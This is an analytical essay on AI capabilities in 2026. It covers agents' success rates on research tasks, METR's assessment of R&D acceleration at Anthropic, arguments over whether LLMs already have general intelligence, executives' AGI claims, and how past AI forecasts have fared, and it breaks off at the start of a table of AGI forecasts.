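iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports figures OpenAI has published on how often its agents complete research tasks for its own staff without help. The agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. A logistic curve through the two recent figures reaches 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, both far short of a working week.

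Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this comparison at the 80% level. He also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. Estimates that extrapolate METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how human time is measured, since METR times contractors who are new to the project. Naam acknowledges this but says it was expected to account for a factor of ten at most. The rest is presumably because real tasks are vaguer and harder to check. Staff may also be giving the agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

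Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Research is harder still, because researchers must also decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an agent can carry out every technical step and still not produce acceptable research.

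The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software developers and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This is what one would expect if writing code is only part of producing software. Somebody still has to decide what to build and whether it is ready, and users have limited time for new programs.

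### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Its own models made these ratings, and leading work under human supervision doesn't show that the work went faster. Anthropic has a separate threshold for pace, reached when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

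METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company and reached a different conclusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Days earlier, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works for OpenAI.

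Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. This needn't conflict with a doubling of pace. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go

$$\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/12}\approx 1.85$$

times as fast. But the figure of 12 comes from informal polls, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

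Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites two economists who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, and he adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, which is faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 for the period since late 2024 but far less than double.

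There is good evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. METR's conclusion also concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that models are improving twice as fast at the work its staff found them bad at, such as designing a useful test.

### An uneven profile

The foundation behind ARC-AGI argued in its April 2026 paper that this pattern arises because reasoning models do well where they already know the subject and where answers can be checked exactly. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against the first condition, unless it had practised on many similar ones. The second condition has held up better. Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 29% of those that involved building environments for training or testing models. Part of the difficulty in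 building a test is deciding what it should measure.

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, got 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis right on all five attempts (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes one of the questions, about California's spending on medical transport). If every question were equally hard and errors were independent, it would be right 91% of the time on any one attempt. An analyst who got one spreadsheet in eleven wrong, without knowing which, would need someone to check all of them. Users have also complained that the model is bad at working out what they want, even though it solves extremely hard problems. Zvi reports this in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, but it is an impression from collected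 reactions, not a measurement.

Good measurements of whether models learn from experience over weeks are much harder to find. ARC-AGI-3 games take people about 20 minutes at most, and what a model learns in one is little use in the next. METR's tasks are self-contained, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do what a professional who knows the job does in a day. The closest evidence from 2026 is indirect, and comes from Astra scoring much lower on the games when it had to rely on its own notes. Notes may not work as well for a job that lasts six weeks, because an agent has to decide what to write down long before it knows what it will need.

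## The claims of 2026 that general intelligence has arrived

Seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that LLMs were already generally intelligent. Two of them are philosophers, and the other two work on machine learning and linguistics. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) called their article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* and answered yes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

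1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means competence across many areas and strong performance within them. It comes in degrees, with no exact threshold.
3. We credit other people with it because of how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
4. The same evidence should count equally for a machine.
5. Current LLMs supply as much of this evidence as we ask of a person, and often more.
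6. So, by reasonable standards, current LLMs have general intelligence.

Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University of California, says the four don't require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or outdo people. This makes their conclusion more modest than it sounds. Someone could accept it and still doubt that an LLM can do an accountant's job.

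Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level covers gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They think the leading LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that the third should not be required for general intelligence because so few people reach it.

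For people, these levels are cumulative. Anyone who can solve olympiad problems can also remember a conversation from last week. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard and zero for storing new memories. A machine can therefore reach the expert level while lacking abilities that every ordinary adult has, so premise 5 holds only for the abilities that the three levels test.

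The standard also shifts within the article. Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by saying that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that they can't define general intelligence by what humans can do and then dismiss some human abilities as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues could fix this by stating that movement isn't a cognitive task. Hawking is still a poor example, because he fell ill at about 21. His case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that anything can acquire it without ever having had a body.

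### Is behaviour enough?

Premise 4 is the weakest step. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right answers with no intelligence. His more useful point was that when a person gives a good answer, part of the evidence of intelligence is that a person gave it. He compares this to seeing an apple in a shop, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations.

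Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let $C$ mean that a candidate has broad competence, and $E$ that it passes a certain exam:

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\neg C\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid\neg C)}$$

Suppose that a broadly competent candidate, human or machine, passes a test 95% of the time, and that we start with even odds that a candidate is broadly competent. A person without broad competence might pass 1% of the time, so a pass makes a person's broad competence about 99% likely. A narrow model trained on thousands of old papers might pass half the time, so a pass makes a model's broad competence only 66% likely. On an unfamiliar test that narrow models pass only 5% of the time, a pass would raise that to 95%. So the same result can be weaker evidence for a machine than for a person, but a well-chosen test can make up the difference. Astra's results on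 unfamiliar games therefore support Chen and colleagues better than exam results do.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argued for a stronger asymmetry between people and LLMs. He argues that because we don't fully know how the human mind works, we have no alternative to intelligence as an explanation of what people do. For LLMs, the statistical prediction of tokens is already a sufficient explanation, in his view, and to establish AGI someone would have to show behaviour that it can't fully explain.

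No machine could pass that test, since its mechanism produces everything it does. Nor could people, if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. "Predicting tokens" also describes what training rewards, not the method a network has learned. The same training could produce, for example, a memorised table of products or a procedure that multiplies numbers of any length. Vannacci is right that what we know about LLMs should affect how we read their behaviour, but the calculation above already allows for that.

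### Objections about understanding, goals and learning

LLMs solved new olympiad problems in 2025 and Erdős problem 728 in 2026. At least in mathematics, then, some critics were wrong to predict that LLMs must fail on truly new problems because they are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training text. Critics can still say that models only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) believes this, but adds that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too.

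Another commenter there answered that the distinction is hard to apply to inputs with many features. If a new text has a 99% chance of falling within the range of the training examples on each of 1,000 independent features, its chance of doing so on all of them is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. By that standard, nearly everything a model handles is extrapolation. Asking how performance changes as tasks become less familiar is more informative.

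A second objection is that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This reply makes the dispute testable, but the tests have to cover unusual circumstances, because a model can answer ordinary questions well without an accurate world model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and its directions got much worse when the researchers forced detours.

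Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions well. The comparison suits a system whose job is answering questions, but running a small business is also a cognitive task, and part of it is noticing what needs doing. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, similarly objects that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations. Agents have since weakened his objection. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra had to work out the goal before pursuing it, though a person still had to start the game.

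The reply to the objection about slow learning is less convincing. Children learn a concept from a few examples, whereas LLMs need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess skill, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. An employer would also prefer the faster learner, because jobs keep changing. They assume that intelligence is what a system can already do, which is what the critics dispute.

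They also point out that people confidently state false memories, so made-up answers shouldn't disqualify an LLM. Errors alone shouldn't, but errors that come without warning are worse. A commenter on Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, so listeners know when to check. An LLM that made no more mistakes than she does would still be harder to rely on if it couldn't do the same.

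### Doubts about the question

Some readers thought the question itself was confused. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the article, argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. The post also criticises the move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which people often use to mean superintelligence. Kenny Easwaran, another commenter on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have agreed that people have general intelligence. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, but he never claimed that human minds are universal in the same way.

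Commenters on Leiter Reports raised two further problems. The first is what counts as "an LLM", since the line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two conversations with the same model, may be a marketing convention. Testers can mostly avoid this problem by naming the model and the harness, though Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that they have to name both. The second is that an LLM uses far more data, memory and energy than a person. The commenter who raised this compared crediting an LLM with human intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. The difference in resources matters for judging how efficient a mind is, but not for judging what the system can do.

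### What Brockman and Huang said

The company heads who made similar claims in September gave much less argument for them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he also said "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves.

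When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler. Before the launch, he had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that some model around this time would cross most people's threshold for AGI, but he was not definite about which: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". Days before the launch, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*.

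Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman tied the "AGI era" to computer use, meaning that Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. He didn't name a test. The Next Web gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while Fortune gave it as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at most kinds of economically valuable work, and nobody has shown that Astra does.

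Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. According to The Free Press Journal, he credited Astra and mentioned the Nvidia hardware that had trained it, with another 400,000 Nvidia processors to follow. He did not define AGI in the post. In March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he had said AGI already existed in the sense of an AI that could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this test to Huang, but Fortune (2026) had reported at the time that Fridman proposed it. No AI is known to have built such a company, with or without a human partner. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

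Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that the post was closer to marketing than measurement. But it also accuses Marcus of changing his criteria, because he helped write the ten-domain definition and then judged Astra by ten tasks he had drawn up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. The dates don't support this, since Marcus and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, ten months before the definition appeared.

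Forrester is more convincing about the list's difficulty. The list includes laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours, which most adults could manage, but also writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few people can do. A system that failed the screenplay task could still match a well-educated adult. Marcus and Brundage asked for only eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality.

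AGI Society's report compares the evidence on Astra with each proposed test. It lists only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The report also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI presented a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. If the proof is right, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build but not of Astra's abilities.

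Astra's most impressive result came on ARC Prize's games, but the foundation did not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and its games sample only a narrow range of skills. Toby Walsh went further and told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but one such failure would count only against a definition that requires every human ability, and definitions usually require only most of them.

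### Marcus on unfamiliar cases

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well near their training examples and badly away from them. In one of his early experiments, small networks learned to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. A person shown the same examples and then given 1111 would probably answer 1111, but the networks typically answered 1110. The last digit had been 0 in every training example, and learning to copy the other digits did not teach the networks to copy that one.

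LLMs copy odd numbers without trouble, so the argument needs a harder test. High scores on tasks clearly outside the training distribution would count against it, and the results of 2026 count against it considerably. Agents solved nearly all the problems in four rare programming languages, and Astra completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's private games. The claim that systems built on LLMs can't generalise beyond familiar cases can no longer be defended unless OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, which outsiders can't check.

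The weaker claim that performance becomes less reliable as tasks become less familiar still holds. The agents also succeeded partly by writing Python, which consists of explicit rules and symbols. Marcus has long recommended combining these with neural networks, so the agents' success supports his recommendation, even though it is evidence against his account of what neural networks lack.

### LeCun on world models

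Yann LeCun thinks that a system trained mainly on text can't learn how the physical world works. He wants machines that learn mostly from video and other sensory data, and that predict the consequences of their actions in an abstract form. One of his arguments compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in

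$$16{,}000\times3{,}600\times2\times10^{6}\approx1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

through the eyes alone. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and children who are born blind also grow up generally intelligent, so the volume of visual data can't be what matters most.

His other well-known argument is that small errors add up, as they did in the long Tower of Hanoi solutions. In his view, each token has some chance of sending an answer off course for good, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. This assumes that models can't recover from errors, but reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, and agents run tests, which is how they repaired the first draft of the Bun port.

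Astra learned, in a limited way, to predict an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. According to ARC Prize, it wrote notes on each game's objects and rules in a shorthand it invented. In a separate harness that let it run code, it built a simulation of a maze with guards and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is a world model by Chen and colleagues' definition, and it counts against the claim that LLMs can't form one. But the maze is a grid with fixed rules and no randomness. LeCun is mainly concerned with physical environments, where a robot has to predict how a towel will fold or a glass will slide, and success at grid games is little evidence about those.

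Brockman takes the opposite view. In the spring, he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had definitively answered how far text models could go, and that these models would reach AGI. OpenAI had just given up video generation when he made this forecast, which remains untested on physical tasks.

### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that an LLM learns what people would say rather than what will happen. People and animals act, see whether the result was what they expected, and adjust throughout their lives, whereas an LLM's parameters stop changing once its developer finishes training it. Sutton and the AlphaGo researcher David Silver, who wrote an essay together in 2025, both expect the next large gains to come from systems that learn from their own experience.

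Part of Sutton's objection is already out of date, because reasoning models learn from the results of their own attempts during training. The part that still applies is about learning after release. His objection would be much weaker if a model started a job as a beginner, improved steadily over several months, and kept the improvement without its developer retraining it. No 2026 result comes close to testing this, since the games at which Astra did so well took people only about ten minutes each.

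Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in written notes is a detail, and that notes had worked far better than he would have expected. He is right that only behaviour matters to a user, but notes can hold only what the model can put into words. MYCIN's makers met the same limit with a specialist who could explain what a purple rash meant but not how to recognise one. Written records may also leave out important things. A commenter on Leiter Reports mentions a finding by law professors that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter attributes this to training on written opinions, which omit many of a judge's real reasons.

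Brockman also said, in favour of LLMs, that OpenAI's staff had spent months writing instructions to show models how the company does things, and that many of these now make Astra's work worse. He thinks Astra finds better methods than the ones the staff wrote down. If so, it needs less instruction than earlier models did, but this isn't evidence that it learns on the job.

### Karpathy on missing parts

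In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy said that agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle images and sound well enough, couldn't really use a computer, and couldn't learn continually. He expected developers to solve these problems, but only after years of work.

A list like this is easy to check, and it has already become shorter. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating desktop software, and Brockman thinks computer use has crossed a threshold. Continual learning is still missing, for the reasons Sutton gives. Karpathy also stressed reliability, comparing agents to self-driving cars, in which each further "nine" (from 90% to 99% to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the last. The economist Basil Halperin gave Roytburg an everyday example: GPT-5.6 moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify when he asked, but he had to supervise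 it for three hours. GPT-5.6 was the model before Astra, so the example shows that reliability was a serious problem until recently, but not that it still is.

### Who gains from the claim

Huang sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and Marcus asked whether this gave him a financial reason to announce AGI. It did, but Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first day of trading after his post, while shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%.

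OpenAI's incentives have changed with its Microsoft contract. The $100 billion condition in their earlier agreement referred to returns for early investors, according to a report cited by The Decoder. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until an expert panel verified AGI. Under those terms, early verification would have saved OpenAI money at Microsoft's expense.

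In April 2026 the companies removed this incentive. Microsoft (2026) states that OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and Brockman told reporters in September that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract. His claim about Astra therefore did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. OpenAI may still have had other money at stake. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* relays a report that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

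Sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models, so he gains if investors decide that LLMs are a dead end. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising neural networks. Mikhail Belkin, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, suggests that people resist the conclusion that general intelligence has arrived because it threatens their sense of being uniquely intelligent. These motives don't settle who is right, but they are a reason to check each side's evidence more carefully. Huang, however, gave no evidence for his claim.

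Halperin prefers to look at what investors do with their money. If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, they would save less and borrow more against their future income, which would raise interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, which are interest rates after inflation. So if investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but they hardly moved when Astra came out. Halperin also cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases.

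So investors don't seem to expect explosive growth. They could be wrong, and they aren't judging whether Astra is intelligent. A system could satisfy Chen and colleagues' definition and still add little to growth if companies were slow to use it or couldn't trust it with whole jobs.

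## How forecasts have fared, and whether this boom repeats the earlier ones

AI researchers' reputation for promising too much rests largely on a few quotations, such as Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Famous failures can't show how accurate forecasts have been in general, so several researchers have collected as many forecasts as they could find.

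### Counting the forecasts

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of the field, looked up many predictions in their original sources, and concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful products for narrow subjects. A collection of published forecasts that he examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992. All three were based on the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

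The early optimists didn't persuade everyone. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1961 discussion, John McCarthy tried to talk John Pierce of Bell Labs out of his doubts, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Others pushed their dates back. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would trigger an explosion of scientific progress by 1978, 16 years ahead. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, 24 years ahead.

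Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts predicted no better than amateurs, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones. They found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

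The comparison with amateurs was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Brooks, Moravec and others were counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Predictions still clustered in most groups, but the data no longer supported the claim that expertise makes no difference.

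AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version of the same collection, with 65 predictions. All six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years ahead, and 30 years was the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%. Public statements also make the field look more optimistic than it was, presumably because people with surprising views are more likely to announce them. In about half of the comparisons AI Impacts made, surveys gave later dates than public statements by similar people, and the overall difference was around a decade.

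None of this measures overestimation directly, because until AGI exists, a forecast of its arrival can only be proved wrong by being too early. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred people each picked a different year from 1980 to 2079, and that AGI arrives in 2030. Fifty of them will have been too early, one right and 49 too late, so the group had no bias. But by the end of 2025, 46 of the forecasts would have come due, all of them too early. The failed dates do show that those forecasters were wrong. To find out whether people generally expect too much of AI, researchers need forecasts that can prove either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

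### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He wrote most of them as "no earlier than" a certain year. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up pretty well, although he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

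He had predicted that no laboratory would have a household robot that could cope with steps and clutter before 2026, and that no robot would be able to carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door before 2025. By January 2026 he had seen neither kind of robot. He had also expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational program that kept track of context over long periods. LLMs talk far better than he had expected, but he didn't think they had an adequate memory.

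His best-known successful prediction was that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published. He counts LLMs as that next big thing, as they took off in 2023 and rely on a design from 2017, though he admits he had no idea it would be LLMs. Counting them is generous, since LLMs are themselves deep networks. He says the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 programme surprised him most. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his list, and 582 times eight years later.

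In mid-2026, Brooks settled seven more predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, leaving 19 open. Two of the seven were about robots that physically help elderly people and robots that deliver parcels to the door. He had not expected either to be in use before 2028, and he now saw no chance of either arriving sooner. He also loosened his definition of a driverless taxi to include cars that get help from remote staff, which made his prediction about taxi services in 50 cities harder to get right.

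A "no earlier than" prediction is correct however late the event happens, so a list of them favours a pessimist. Brooks's predictions would still have been wrong if robots had advanced as quickly as many companies promised. His list is good evidence that people expected too much of machines in homes and on roads, but it included no prediction about how well models would do at mathematics or programming.

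### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the score was 50.3%. They had not expected models to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. Progress was also faster than predicted on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, where the best score was 68% and the forecast was 57.1%, but slower than predicted on recognising images altered to fool the model.

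The MATH result came from a single model, Minerva, and Google published it on the day the forecasts closed. The best score a day earlier was still about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if it had closed then. Progress on a new benchmark can come in large jumps, and the forecasters' main mistake was to assign almost no probability to one. One reader pointed out that they could have taken a warning from an earlier language benchmark, where scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

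Some forecasters learned from this. A year later the best score on MATH was 69.6%, close to the predictions of Steinhardt and users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, had done worse. In the first round of a 2022 tournament, they had given a 5% chance that the best score would be above 55% in 2024.

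Newer surveys have had the same problem. The median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Based on results published since the survey, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. An earlier report on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. If OpenAI's proposed proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, is correct, this has already happened.

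Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, rose especially fast. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later, and Epoch AI declared the set too easy to measure further progress. The two scores aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the set in the meantime, reducing it from 50 problems to 43, but removing faulty problems can't account for most of the rise.

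Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on FrontierMath as a whole and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and fairly close on two other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some forecasters who explained their answers had argued that Cybench was hard, rather than extrapolating the existing trend.

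### Forecasts that were too fast

Heads of AI companies have tended to err in the other direction. In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than the smartest person within two years, and no model met that standard in time. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Andrej Karpathy was still writing most of his own code by hand in November, though he stopped doing so in December. He is only one programmer, but his experience suggests that Amodei's forecast was off by months, not decades like Simon's.

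In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed forecast, a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI agents surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and soon take over AI research. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year at the time, but their median dates were somewhat later. When they graded their predictions for 2025, the measures they could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were roughly on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman programmer would become 35, moving the date to about March 2028.

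The scenario predicted somewhat faster progress in its first year than actually occurred. Its writers graded their own forecast, and the dates for its most dramatic predictions have not yet arrived. The steps that follow the superhuman programmer depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research, so the 2025 score is weak evidence of whether they will happen.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the writers moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project explains that METR's new results had led Kokotajlo to assume that time horizons double every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5 months, instead of every 5.5. Every forecaster in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* who changed a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. They were reacting to much of the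 same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than the same number of independent judgements would be.

### Current forecasts for AGI

Published dates for AGI differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they are answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, and its dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Metaculus uses a different definition, which 80,000 Hours criticises in *Shrinking AGI timelines* as too strict, because it requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and also too loose, because it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

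| Forecasters | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
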